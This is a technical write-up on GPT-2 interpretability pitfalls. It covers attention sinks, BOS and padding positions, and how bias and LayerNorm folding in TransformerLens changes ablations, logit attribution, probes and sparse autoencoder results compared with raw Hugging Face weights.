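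A direct call to the Hugging Face model numbers positions by column unless the user supplies other numbers, although the library's generation method corrects them. The correct values can be computed from the mask:

`position_ids = (attention_mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)`

If a researcher builds the mask by hiding every token with id 50256, it wrongly hides the BOS token along with the padding. If the position numbers are computed from this mask, "The" moves to position 0 and becomes the sink, as it would without a BOS token. If positions are numbered by column instead, position 0 is hidden in every row, and the sink may almost disappear from the whole batch. A researcher can't tell from the ids alone which 50256 is the BOS token, so the mask has to come from the step that added the padding.

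`HookedTransformer` computes an attention mask for left-padded input in an ordinary forward pass. It doesn't when a run starts partway through the model with `start_at_layer`, so the developers advise passing the mask explicitly. Otherwise, if an experiment edits the residual stream and resumes from layer 6, text tokens could attend to padding in the second half of the model only.

When the bridge runs the model on a list of strings, it pads them on the left, but its `to_tokens` method uses the tokenizer's own padding side. A token's position in the output of `to_tokens` may therefore differ from its position in the recorded activations.

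A researcher can test for all these errors by running a text alone and in a batch. After removing the padding columns, the researcher should get the same logits both times, apart from rounding. The shorter sentence's eight positions should match columns 0 to 7 of a right-padded batch or columns 2 to 9 of a left-padded one.

### Irregular norm curves in GPT-2 XL

One study found that residual-stream norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per layer. The researchers measured the norm at every position in each of the 48 layers, using a few strings of their own and dozens that GPT-4 had written to resemble GPT-2's training text. On a logarithmic scale, the norm rose in a nearly straight line at most positions. A few positions gave curves that didn't fit this pattern, and the highest curve was far above the rest.

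They traced the highest curve to the end-of-text token at position 0 and the others to positions that held padding. At position 0 the norm rose very steeply in the early layers, levelled off, and then shrank after about layer 35, while the norms at ordinary positions kept growing. The researchers therefore left position 0 out of their averages. In a later test that reused real activations, they took only positions 1 to 6 to avoid the BOS token and the padding.

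Leaving out position 0 matters because one large vector can dominate an average. Suppose ordinary positions have a norm of 100 and position 0 has a norm of 3,000. The average norm is 390 for a text of 10 tokens and 129 for a text of 100 tokens, so the same layer would appear to have much larger activations in short texts.

The researchers suggest that the curves bend because BOS and padding positions can't attend to anything else. Their vectors would then be the same in every text, apart from the position embedding, and GPT-2 could learn to cancel them precisely, which is harder for ordinary words because their vectors vary with the context. The researchers didn't know whether the curves' shape had any further meaning.

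This explanation is sound for position 0, which can attend only to itself, but less certain for the padding. `HookedTransformer` pads on the right by default, so padding tokens can attend to the whole sentence before them unless a mask prevents it. If the researchers used this default, the padding curves need another explanation. They might come from the end-of-text token's own embedding, in which case the token's identity would matter more for norms in GPT-2 XL than it does for the sink in GPT-2 small. Recording the attention patterns at the padding positions would show whether they attend to the sentence.

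The post also attributes the token at position 0 to GPT-2 XL's encoder, but the researchers used TransformerLens, which would have added it by default. If someone repeats the measurement with Hugging Face's tokenizer, the highest curve should be the one for the first word of each string. The padding curves should disappear if they run the strings one at a time.

### Leading spaces and off-by-one positions

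GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a word differently when a space precedes it. " Claire" is a single token, but "Claire" at the start of a text becomes "Cl" and "aire". Adding a BOS token doesn't change this, because it adds no space. In the Claire and Mary prompt, the name is therefore two tokens at the start but one token where GPT-2 has to predict it. The developers suspect that this interferes with the part of the model that handles names. Starting the prompt with a word such as "Yesterday" would give the name its leading space and move it away from position 0.

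A space at the end of a prompt also causes problems. "The cat sat on the " ends with a separate token for the space, so GPT-2 would have to continue with "mat" instead of the much more common " mat". Tokenising two strings separately and joining the results can therefore give different tokens from tokenising the complete sentence, even when the text is identical.

The BOS default often causes position errors. `get_token_position(" cat", "The cat sat on the mat")` returns 2 because the method adds a BOS token to the string before it searches. A researcher who then reads position 2 of a Hugging Face hidden state gets the vector for " sat", with no error message, because position 2 exists in both sequences. The reverse mistake, using a Hugging Face position with TransformerLens activations, gives the token before the intended one. At the start of the text, that is the BOS token, so an ordinary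 first word can appear to have a massive activation.

Which token a published position number refers to also depends on whether a BOS token was added. In *the curious case of the bos token*, position 7 of "The sale ends today. You won't want to miss it!" has an unusual residual stream in layer 11. With the BOS token at position 0, position 7 is " won". Hugging Face's default adds no BOS token, so position 7 is the next token, "'t".

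The demo notebook's search for induction heads has a small off-by-one error involving the sink. The notebook repeats 50 random tokens and averages each head's attention to the position 49 places back. According to a comment in the code, the average covers only the second copy, but the diagonal selected from the 100-by-100 attention pattern has 51 entries, and the first is the attention from position 49, still in the first copy, to position 0. A sink head with 90% of its attention on position 0 and no induction behaviour would get a score of about 0.9 / 51 = 0.018 from this entry, which is far too small to make it look like an induction head.

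Looking up the BOS token by its id is unreliable in a padded batch. With padding on the left, the first 50256 in a shorter row is padding, and with padding on the right, the last one is. For ordinary words, a researcher can avoid a mismatch by searching the ids that the model actually received:

`tokens = model.to_tokens(text)`

`position = model.get_token_position(" cat", tokens)`

The second line receives a tensor, so it can't add another BOS token, and the position it returns is correct for any activations recorded from `tokens`.

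## When do biases make keys, values or heads look anomalous?

For a fixed sequence of tokens, GPT-2 has the same attention patterns and next-token probabilities with raw and processed weights, but some of the vectors used to compute them can differ. This is because a constant can move from one term of a sum to another, or drop out entirely, without changing the result. A key with a strange sign, a value vector close to zero or a head with an unusually large effect may therefore reflect only where the library keeps a constant. The cancellations below follow from algebra, but the numerical examples are invented, so the size of these effects in GPT-2 would have to be measured.

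### The key bias cancels

Every key in a head contains the same bias `b_K`, which adds `q_i · b_K / 8` to query `q_i`'s score for every position. This shared term cancels in the softmax. For example, scores of 1 and −1 for two positions give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the key bias lowers both scores by 2, to −1 and −3, the weights don't change.

*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) concludes that a model can always do without its key biases. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this on the pretrained base and large sizes of RoBERTa and BART. They replaced all the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, then ran 100 sentences. No entry in the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001, a difference they attribute to rounding. Random query or value biases changed some entries in RoBERTa-base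 by more than 10.

They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch with and without key biases, using three random seeds for each. The average test losses were 2.9251 with the biases and 2.9250 without. They didn't replace the biases in the published GPT-2, but a Hugging Face user can run that test on it by setting entries 768 to 1535 of each layer's `c_attn.bias` to zero.

The query bias doesn't cancel in this way, because GPT-2 applies softmax over the keys for each query. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that if softmax ran over the queries for each key, the query bias would be redundant instead of the key bias.

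Gu and colleagues use the term "key bias" differently, for an extra learned key vector that queries can attend to as if it were another token. When they added one to each head and fixed its value vector at zero, the attention sink moved from the first token to the extra key. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with GPT-2 models trained on about 2 billion tokens, in which extra key and value vectors also received most of the attention. An extra key has its own score and can draw attention away from the other keys, whereas GPT-2's `b_K` changes every key's score by the same amount.

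### A negative score in layer 7

The analysis that scaled coordinate 447 found an apparent exception to the attention sink. Although almost all queries from layer 4 onwards aligned with the row of `W_K` for this coordinate, most queries in layer 7, head 0 had a negative dot product with the full key at position 0. The dot product was negative only when the key included its bias.

It would be easy to conclude that the bias turns this head away from position 0. But the bias lowers the scores of all the other keys by the same amount. In the author's comparison, position 0 still had a higher score than the position with the next most attention. The attention depends on differences of the form

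`q_i · (k_0 − k_j) / 8`

and `b_K` is absent from these because both keys contain it. The sign of one score therefore shows nothing about attention.

A key's length can mislead in the same way. The author found that the key at position 0 was much shorter than later keys in the middle layers, so the bias had more influence on its direction. For example, suppose the keys are (3, 0) at position 0 and (0, 1) at position 1, and the query is (1, 0). Ignoring the division by 8, the scores are 3 and 0, and position 0 gets 95% of the attention. Adding a bias of (−3, 0) to both keys changes the first to (0, 0), which has length 0, and the second to (−3, 1), which has length 3.2. The scores become 0 and −3, and position 0 still gets 95%. The distance between the keys is the same in both cases, so it is safer to report than their separate lengths.

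Both libraries return the same full keys, so loading GPT-2 through Hugging Face wouldn't remove the negative score. But the keys can differ once their biases are subtracted. TransformerLens folds LayerNorm's bias into `b_K`, so subtracting `b_K` from a processed key also removes the LayerNorm bias's contribution, which remains when a raw key's own bias is subtracted. The remaining scores can therefore have opposite signs in the two libraries, even though the attention patterns are identical. The original breakdown appears to use processed weights, so repeating it with raw weights may not show the sign flipping at the same step.

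### What counts as the query bias?

Folding also changes the four content and bias terms that make up an attention score. Let `u_i` be the residual-stream vector at position *i* after LayerNorm's centring and division, so that the full LayerNorm output is `n_i = u_i · w + b`. The folded query weights are

`W_Q' = w · W_Q` and `b_Q' = b_Q + b W_Q`

and the folded key weights have the same form. The terms are then:

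| Part of the score, times 8 | Raw weights | Processed weights | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query content with key content | `(n_i W_Q)·(n_j W_K)` | `(u_i W_Q')·(u_j W_K')` | Depends on both positions |
| Query content with key bias | `(n_i W_Q)·b_K` | `(u_i W_Q')·b_K'` | None, the same for every key |
| Query bias with key content | `b_Q·(n_j W_K)` | `b_Q'·(u_j W_K')` | Favours the same keys for every query |
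| Query bias with key bias | `b_Q·b_K` | `b_Q'·b_K'` | None, the same for every key |

The four terms add up to the same score in both columns, but folding moves `(b W_Q)·(n_j W_K)` from the first term to the third, apart from constants that cancel in the softmax. Part of what looks like a match between query and key content with raw weights therefore becomes a fixed preference for that key with processed weights.

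The third term in effect multiplies each key's attention weight, before normalisation, by a factor that doesn't depend on the query. In GPT-2, if the term is 16 higher for one key than for the others, that key's score rises by 2 and its weight before normalisation is multiplied by `exp(2)`, or 7.4. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) proposes attention layers in which every token has an extra score that applies to all queries, and interprets the exponential of that score as a gate on the token's weight. The learned scores came to approximate each key's average query-key score, more closely in deeper layers.

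One way to describe GPT-2's fixed preferences without deciding which constants count as bias is to average the full queries over many positions and texts, then take the dot product of the result with each key. The average query includes the original query bias, LayerNorm's contribution and whatever the residual streams have in common, and it is the same with raw and processed weights.

### Zeroing the query bias in GPT-2

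Setting the query bias to zero removes both `b_Q` and `b W_Q` from every query if the weights are processed, but only `b_Q` if they are raw.

For example, suppose a head's queries and keys are single numbers. Without biases, the query is 0.5. LayerNorm's bias adds 1 and the original query bias adds 2, making the full query 3.5. The key is 1 at position 0 and 0 at the only other position. Ignoring the division of attention scores by 8, position 0 gets 97% of the attention. Zeroing the original query bias reduces the query to 1.5 and position 0's share to 82%. Zeroing the processed bias, which combines both contributions, reduces them to 0.5 and 62%.

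This affects how to interpret a result from Ran-Milo and colleagues, who set GPT-2's query biases to zero and found that average attention to position 0 fell from 0.563 to 0.251. In their formulas, each query is the representation at a position multiplied by the query matrix, plus `b_Q`, with no separate LayerNorm scale or bias. They mention normalisation only when they explain and test their approximation of the first layer.

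Ran-Milo and colleagues probably zeroed the raw biases of the Hugging Face checkpoint and kept its LayerNorms as they were. The formulas alone don't establish this, because a model with folded weights would fit them at least as well, but the released code should make it clear. If they did zero only the raw biases, LayerNorm's bias still added a constant to every query, and some of the remaining 0.251 could come from it. They note that a model without query biases could get a similar effect by passing a constant feature through `W_Q`, and GPT-2's LayerNorm bias is such a feature.

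The published figures don't reveal what zeroing the processed bias would do. If `b W_Q` favours position 0, the attention should fall below 0.251, and if it works against position 0, more of the sink should remain. Even this is only a rough guide, since changing attention in early layers also changes the input to later ones. The likely scale of the effect is easier to judge. If every head behaved like the average, a fall from 0.563 to 0.251 would correspond to lowering position 0's score by about 1.35 relative to the others. A researcher can calculate LayerNorm's share for each head,

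`(b W_Q)·(k_0 − k_j) / 8`

and see whether it is small or large next to 1.35.

Either intervention can also be reproduced in the other model. With processed weights, setting the folded query bias to `b W_Q`, computed from the raw parameters, removes only the original bias. With raw weights, setting `b_Q` to `−b W_Q` removes both constants.

The same ambiguity affects measurements that involve no intervention. To compare the third term across positions, Ran-Milo and colleagues subtract its smallest value in each text, layer and head. This removes any constant that comes from the keys but not the difference between `b_Q` and `b_Q'`, so a plot of the term can change after folding, as can the cosine similarity between the query bias and position 0's key. Their finding that the bias lines up with coordinates 138, 378 and 447 could also look weaker or stronger, because folding multiplies each row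 of `W_K` by LayerNorm's scale for that coordinate.

### Values that look empty

Values have a similar freedom. Attention weights sum to 1, so for any constant vector `c`,

`Σ_j A_ij v_j = Σ_j A_ij (v_j − c) + c`

TransformerLens sets `c = b_V + b W_V` and moves it to the layer's output bias. This is a natural choice because it removes every learned constant from the values, but the identity holds for any vector `c`. Setting `c = v_0`, the value at position 0 of a given text, would make that value exactly zero in every head.

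In this example a head puts 90% of its attention on position 0 and 10% on position 5, and its value bias is (0, 2):

| | Position 0 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value with bias folded | (0.1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Length of that value | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Value with raw weights | (0.1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Length of that value | 2.0 | 3.6 |

With processed weights, position 0 looks nearly empty because its value is 30 times shorter than position 5's. With raw weights, it looks fairly ordinary. Some researchers multiply attention by the length of the value to measure how much a position contributes, not just how much attention it gets. By this measure, positions 0 and 5 contribute 0.09 and 0.30 with processed weights, but 1.80 and 0.36 with raw weights. The apparent main contributor changes from position 5 to position 0, although the head's outputs, (0.39, 0) and (0.39,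 2), differ only by the bias.

Raw weights can also make the value at a sink look smaller than folded weights do. For example, if the folded value at position 0 is (0, −2) and the bias is (0, 2), the raw value is their sum, which is zero.

The folded value is more useful for judging whether a head is inactive when it attends to position 0, because the head would add the bias wherever it attended. The value doesn't have to be small for the head to be inactive, though. When an end-of-text token is at position 0, its value is the same in every text, so a head that puts all its attention there writes a fixed vector. GPT-2 could have learned to offset that vector elsewhere, for example in an output bias.

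A model can depend on its value biases even if they are uninformative. When Namazifar and colleagues replaced the value biases in a RoBERTa-large model with random numbers, its accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 96.4% to 49.1%. Randomising the query biases instead reduced it to 70.1%. Random value biases add an arbitrary constant to the residual stream in every layer, whereas folding keeps the original constant and only changes where it is stored.

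### Value norms reported at attention sinks

Several studies have found unusually small value vectors at attention sinks. Gu and colleagues report that the first token's value vector has a small norm. In their models with an extra key, they also fixed the norm of the extra value vector at different sizes. When the norm was larger, the sink moved from the extra key back to the first token, which is consistent with sinks forming where the value vector adds little to the output.

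Value-bias folding can't explain small value norms in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which the analysis of coordinate 447 also covers. Their linear layers have no biases, and they use RMSNorm, which normally has a scale but no bias. Folding that scale into `W_V` doesn't change the values, so their norms are the same under both conventions.

GPT-2 small does have these biases. The same analysis found that its value vectors at position 0 were much shorter than those at other positions in the middle layers. This seems to be a measurement of folded values, and with raw values the contrast could be smaller or larger. The change has a limit that depends only on the weights, since for every position

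`| ‖v_raw‖ − ‖v_folded‖ | ≤ ‖b_V + b W_V‖`

If the right-hand side is small compared with the values at ordinary positions, the choice of library can't create much contrast. If it is several times longer than the folded value at position 0, the sink will look empty only after folding. Making these comparisons for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would show which ones the choice affects.

The split between `W_V` and `W_O` is also arbitrary, so researchers comparing heads should use the length of `v W_O`, the vector the value would add to the residual stream with an attention weight of 1.

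### One head's share of a prediction

Because the final residual stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can measure how much each part of GPT-2 adds to a chosen token's score, or to the difference between two tokens' scores. For the prompt about Claire and Mary, it could show which heads raise the score of " Claire" relative to that of " Mary".

Let `c` be one component's output, `σ` the standard deviation that the final LayerNorm divides by, and `w_f` and `b_f` that LayerNorm's scale and bias. Let `d` be the raw unembedding vector for " Claire" minus the one for " Mary". The component then contributes

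`(c − mean(c)) · (w_f · d) / σ`

where `w_f · d` multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The contributions of all the components, plus `b_f · d`, add up to the logit difference.

A head's measured contribution depends on whether its value bias has been folded. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) calculates a head's output by multiplying `z`, its weighted average of values, by `W_O`. With raw weights, `z` includes the value bias, so the head's output includes a constant vector that is the same whatever the head attends to. After folding, that vector is counted in a separate row labelled "bias", which collects the output biases of all the layers.

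Suppose two heads in the same layer contribute 0.2 and 0.3 to the difference after folding, and their value biases contribute 1.5 and −1.5. With raw weights the heads appear to contribute 1.7 and −1.2, though the total is still 0.5. The first head seems to push the difference strongly towards " Claire" and the second away from it, but both effects come from the biases, whose contributions don't depend on what the heads attend to.

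This error is most likely with a single prompt. If a researcher also runs the prompt with the names exchanged, `d` changes sign, and so does the constant's contribution. That contribution nearly cancels in the average over both prompts if `σ` is similar for each. A contribution that depends on which name the head attends to can remain in the average.

Attribution to a whole attention layer doesn't have this problem, because the layer's output includes `b_O` and therefore the value biases with either set of weights. MLPs have a related problem with both sets. TransformerLens counts an MLP's output bias as part of the MLP when it reports the MLP as a whole, but puts it in the "bias" row when it splits the MLP into neurons, so the neurons' contributions don't add up to the MLP's.

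### Are attributions from raw weights wrong?

In the version 3 guide, the TransformerLens developers recommend compatibility mode for direct logit attribution because raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions". In the source code, the method `logit_attrs` subtracts each component's mean, divides by the recorded `σ`, and takes the dot product with the relevant columns of `W_U`, but never multiplies by the scale `w_f`. This is correct for processed weights, whose `W_U` already includes the scale, but with raw weights the calculation omits it.

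The omission can change which component appears most important. Suppose the final LayerNorm has scale (2, 1, 0.5) and no bias, `d` is (1, 0, 3), and two components have outputs of (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) after centring and division:

| Final LayerNorm's scale | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Applied once | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Applied twice | 2.83 | 1.33 | 4.17 |

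Only the middle row is right. The last row shows the opposite mistake, combining the folded and centred `W_U` from TransformerLens with the output of Hugging Face's final LayerNorm.

With raw weights, the contributions still add up to the model's actual logit difference if a researcher multiplies `d` by `w_f` and includes every term. The embeddings, the MLPs and the whole attention layers then contribute the same amounts as with processed weights. Individual heads differ only by their value biases, and the "bias" row makes up the difference. A simple check is to add up all the contributions and compare the total with GPT-2's actual logit difference. In the example, leaving out the scale gives 4 instead of 3.5.

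Raw weights and a centred unembedding give the same contribution to the logit difference between two tokens, but not to a single token's logit. If a component adds 5.2 to " Claire" and 5 on average to every token in the vocabulary, its contribution to " Claire" is 5.2 with raw weights and a more informative 0.2 after TransformerLens centres the unembedding.

The guide also recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens, but according to the documentation in the TransformerLens source code, a logit lens that applies the final LayerNorm and then the complete unembedding is correct with or without folding. When `accumulated_resid` prepares the residual streams of all the layers for the logit lens, it applies the model's own final LayerNorm, which still contains `w_f` if the weights are raw. Some other tools require an unfolded model. For example, the Tuned Lens package, which reads predictions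 from intermediate layers, applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False`.

Under both conventions, direct logit attribution keeps `σ` fixed at its recorded value, but removing a component from the residual stream would usually change `σ` and so rescale all the other contributions. In the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removing a component doesn't cause this rescaling, so direct logit attribution gives the component's exact direct effect.

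## When do edits and trained tools give different results on raw and processed weights?

Raw and processed weights give GPT-2 the same predictions when the forward pass runs unmodified. But researchers often modify it, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero to see how much a prediction depends on it. The same edit can have different effects in the two models, because an activation of zero may not represent the same state in both.

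An edit gives equal results on raw and processed weights if the two sets of activations still match afterwards under the conversions derived earlier. Those conversions account for two differences. The processed residual stream lacks the mean of each raw vector, and the processed attention value vectors lack a constant that depends on the head.

### Removing an attention head

A head's weighted average of values, `z`, differs between the two models by a constant:

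`z_raw = z_processed + c`, where `c = b_V + b W_V`

Zero ablation sets `z` to zero. This also removes `c` with raw weights, but leaves it in place with processed weights because `c` is already in the layer's output bias. Zeroing the query bias likewise removes different constants with raw and processed weights.

Mean ablation replaces `z` with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another prompt. The replacement, like the original `z`, contains `c` in the raw model but not in the processed one, so the two models give the same results.

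The head in the earlier example puts 90% of its attention on position 0 and 10% on position 5. Its folded values at those positions are (0.1, 0) and (3, 0), and its constant `c` is (0, 2). We assume that its average `z` over many texts is (0.5, 0) with processed weights and (0.5, 2) with raw weights. The table shows what the head and its constant contribute together before multiplication by `W_O`, regardless of where the library stores the constant.

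| Edit | Raw weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.39, 2) | (0.39, 2) |
| Set `z` to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Replace `z` with the same model's average | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Replace `z` with the raw model's average | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Set the attention to position 0 to zero after the softmax | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 2) |
| Block position 0 before the softmax | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

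Saved averages are therefore not interchangeable between raw and processed models. If a researcher records them with Hugging Face and inserts them into a processed model, the bias is counted twice. Results can also differ when a researcher edits the attention pattern. For example, deleting a weight of 0.9 after the softmax leaves a total of 0.1, so the raw head keeps only a tenth of its bias. Blocking the position before the softmax avoids this, because the remaining weights then add up to 1.

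Zero ablation can make a head look more important with raw weights than with processed weights. In the earlier attribution example, a head contributed 0.2 to a logit difference and its value bias contributed 1.5. Zeroing the head would directly lower the difference by 1.7 with raw weights but by 0.2 with processed weights. The TransformerLens developers argue that the value bias has nothing to do with the head, which favours the smaller figure. Mean ablation is a better test than either, because a head's typical output may contain a further constant that later layers rely on. Setting `z` to `c` with raw weights reproduces the processed-weight zero ablation, and setting `z` to `−c` with processed weights reproduces the raw-weight one.

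A tutorial for Tuned Lens sets up a resample ablation, but its code applies zero ablation to the output of a single MLP and leaves the comparison of the two methods as an exercise. GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1754 to 17" and should continue with a number above 54. The tutorial also runs the prompt with "01" in place of "54", records the components' outputs, and defines a function that can swap them into the original run. This swap would remove the information about the starting year but keep everything the two prompts share, including the biases.

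The tutorial loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False` and leaves the other defaults on, which creates a third convention for zero ablation. With these settings, value-bias folding moves only `b_V` to the output bias, and `b W_V` stays in the values. Zeroing `z` therefore removes `b W_V` but not `b_V`.

Zeroing a complete layer output is safer because `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` include the layer's output bias in both models and differ only in their mean, which doesn't affect later layers. Zeroing one MLP neuron or a token's embedding also gives the same predictions in both models. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the embedding edit to test the sink. But zeroing `z` in all 12 heads isn't equivalent to zeroing the attention layer, because it leaves the output bias, whose value depends on the processing.

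### Changing one coordinate of the residual stream

Suppose a researcher zeroes the third coordinate in the three-number example. The raw vector (1, 2, 6) becomes (1, 2, 0), and the processed vector (−2, −1, 3) becomes (−2, −1, 0). The next LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which leaves (0, 1, −1) in the raw model, where the edited coordinate is now the lowest, and (−1, 0, 1) in the processed model, where it is the highest.

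The results differ because a zero in the processed vector corresponds to a raw value of `μ`, the mean of the raw vector at that position. The difference is modest for the massive activation in coordinate 447. If the spike is 3,000 and the other coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, then `μ` is 3.9. Zeroing the coordinate lowers its normalised value from about 27.7 to about 0 with raw weights and to 0.98 with processed weights. Both edits remove nearly all of the spike, so a large effect on the attention sink should appear in both libraries, but precise measurements might differ.

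Setting the coordinate to the average of the other 767 avoids the problem, because LayerNorm then turns it into zero in both models. In the example, the vectors become (1, 2, 1.5) and (−2, −1, −1.5), and centring turns both into (−0.5, 0.5, 0).

Copying a whole residual-stream vector from another position or prompt gives the same result on raw and processed weights. The vector can even come from the other library, since it differs only in its mean, which GPT-2 ignores. Copying a single coordinate can give different results, because the two edits differ by the gap between the raw means of the source and destination vectors.

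Researchers also remove directions that involve many coordinates. If `d` is a direction of length 1, the usual edit is

`x − (x·d) d`

and the component removed, `x·d`, differs between the models by `μ Σ_i d_i`. Zeroing a coordinate is the case where `d` has a single 1 and its entries sum to 1. Subtracting the mean from `d` and restoring its length to 1 makes the edit equivalent under both conventions.

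Adding a fixed vector to the stream needs no such correction. For example, raising one coordinate by 10 has the same effect in both models. Multiplying a coordinate by a factor `α` has different effects in the two models because the size of the change depends on the starting value. The two changes differ by `(α − 1) μ`.

Even when the models agree, an edit before LayerNorm can affect more than its target. According to the analysis that scaled coordinate 447, scaling it before normalisation shifts the mean, and LayerNorm passes that shift to every other coordinate. LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation matters more for a massive activation. Raising the spike from 3,000 to 3,300 hardly changes its normalised value, which is already near the maximum of 27.7, but it raises the standard deviation from 108 to 119, so the other coordinates shrink by about 9%. The edits in that analysis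 avoided these side effects by adding or subtracting 0.1 after normalisation.

That choice makes the result depend on LayerNorm folding. An increase of 0.1 in the folded output is multiplied by a matrix row that already includes the learned scale `w[k]`. If `w[k]` were 0.05, the same increase in Hugging Face's LayerNorm output would change the attention score about 20 times as much. The direction of the effect should normally stay the same if `w[k]` is positive.

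Adding the same constant to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream doesn't change either model's predictions. Adding it after LayerNorm can change the queries, keys and values in Hugging Face but not in TransformerLens, because the columns of the folded reading weights sum to zero and cancel the constant, while raw columns needn't.

### Probes and the missing mean

The mean also matters to tools that read GPT-2's activations from outside. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a word is a verb. It multiplies the activation by a weight vector `p` and adds a constant. Suppose a researcher trains it on a centred residual stream `y`, then gives it the raw stream `x`, which is `y` with `μ` added to every coordinate:

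`p·x = p·y + μ Σ_i p_i`

The last term is the error. It vanishes if the probe's weights sum to zero, which a researcher can ensure by subtracting their mean from each weight. This doesn't change the probe's predictions on centred activations. Training the probe on these activations with a squared-weight penalty also makes its weights sum to zero, because the zero-sum version makes identical predictions with a smaller penalty.

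A probe trained on raw activations is harder to transfer because it can use the mean, which processing removes from the stream. In GPT-2, the mean may carry information because the mean of a token's shared embedding vector can affect that token's logit, so training can shape it. A successful probe could therefore detect information that no layer reads from the stream. Retraining the probe on centred vectors would show whether its accuracy depends on the mean.

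### Autoencoders given the wrong activations

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, chosen from thousands. A standard one first computes the features and then reconstructs the activation from them:

`f = ReLU((x − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)`

`x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec`

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are inactive for a given token. Each column of `W_enc` acts like a probe, and an unexpected mean `μ` shifts feature *j* before the ReLU by `μ` times the sum of column *j*. For example, a column of (0.5, 0.5, −0.2) gives −2.1 on the centred vector (−2, −1, 3) but 0.3 on the raw vector (1, 2, 6). With no biases, the feature is active only on the raw vector.

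If an autoencoder trained on centred activations receives raw ones, the reconstruction also lacks their mean. Assuming that the features don't change and the reconstruction has mean zero,

`‖x − x̂‖² = ‖y − x̂‖² + 768 μ²`

The second term increases the reconstruction error, but the missing mean doesn't affect GPT-2's output, so inserting `x̂` into the model gives the same loss as before. A researcher who looks only at the reconstruction error may overestimate the damage.

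How often features switch depends on the size of the mean. If `μ` is at the chance level of about 3.6% of the standard deviation, the shift for an encoder column with similarly scattered weights would also be about 3.6% of the typical variation in its output, so mainly borderline features would switch. A larger mean in the real stream, or a column with a large sum, would produce a larger shift and make switching more likely.

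Mismatches at other points in the network need different corrections. An autoencoder trained on `z` needs the constant `c` added or removed, which can always be computed from the weights. One trained on LayerNorm outputs needs a correction for the learned scale and bias. Processing doesn't change MLP neuron activations, so autoencoders trained on them need no correction.

### What SAELens recommends

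SAELens is a Python library for training and using sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoders accept any tensor with the right dimension, here 768, and don't check whether it comes from a raw or a processed stream. An autoencoder trained on one will therefore run on the other without an error message.

The main safeguard is a warning in SAELens' *Usage Guide*, which advises loading a `HookedTransformer` with `from_pretrained_no_processing` because most autoencoders were trained on raw activations and the default processing "may break your SAE". For training, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says it is often best to set `center_writing_weights` to `False`. That setting is enough to get raw values for the residual stream and layer outputs, but an autoencoder for `z` also needs `fold_value_biases=False`.

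The general advice to load GPT-2 without processing may be wrong for some older autoencoders. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes 12 of them and dates from early 2024, when TransformerLens centred the residual stream by default. If the training code used that default, loading GPT-2 without processing would create the mismatch that the advice is meant to prevent.

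The accompanying loader reduced this risk by rebuilding the training model together with the autoencoder. Someone who downloads only the autoencoder has to match the model by hand. The first place to look is the training options in its `cfg.json` file, particularly the arguments passed to the model loader. Example code isn't a reliable guide. *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, the card for a converted set of OpenAI's autoencoders, uses plain `from_pretrained`, contrary to the library's general advice, though either loader would work for an autoencoder that subtracts each input's mean itself.

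The decoder bias can also help show whether the training data was raw or centred. In the 2024 post, it starts at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of central point. For centred vectors that point has mean zero, so `sae.b_dec.mean()` should probably stay close to zero after training. A value clearly different from zero and close to the average mean of the raw stream would suggest raw training data. If the raw means are tiny, this test can't distinguish raw from centred data, but then the choice hardly matters.

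Normal predictions don't rule out a mismatch between the autoencoder and the model's weights. With `use_error_term=True`, SAELens restores the original activation by adding the reconstruction error back to the autoencoder's output, so GPT-2 predicts the next token as usual even if the recorded features are wrong.

For TransformerLens 3, SAELens provides `SAETransformerBridge`, which wraps the bridge and keeps its raw weights. The guide calls this class a beta and recommends the older `HookedSAETransformer` for GPT-2. However, the guide appears to predate the April 2026 release, because it also calls TransformerLens 3 a beta. `HookedSAETransformer` extends `HookedTransformer`, so it works only with TransformerLens releases that still include `HookedTransformer`. On a plain bridge, a researcher with an autoencoder trained on centred residual vectors can subtract the mean from each vector before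 encoding it. Compatibility mode would do the same for the whole model.

Inputs longer than an autoencoder's training context can cause errors that resemble a processing fault. The *0-RES-JB* configuration page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists a context size of 128 for the first autoencoder in a GPT-2 small set. That autoencoder was therefore not trained on the position embeddings for positions 128 to 1,023, and poor reconstruction at those positions would be unsurprising with either raw or processed weights.

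The same page gives the hook as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, which is the residual stream before the layer. The Hugging Face example in the SAELens guide records a layer's output, so adapting it for an autoencoder at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` requires the output of `transformer.h.7`, not `transformer.h.8`.

### A GPT-2 with an enormous epsilon

Processing can also fail when a loader copies the parameters correctly but changes a setting the model depends on. This happened with a version of GPT-2 small that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code always applies LayerNorm, so the released model had to neutralise it.

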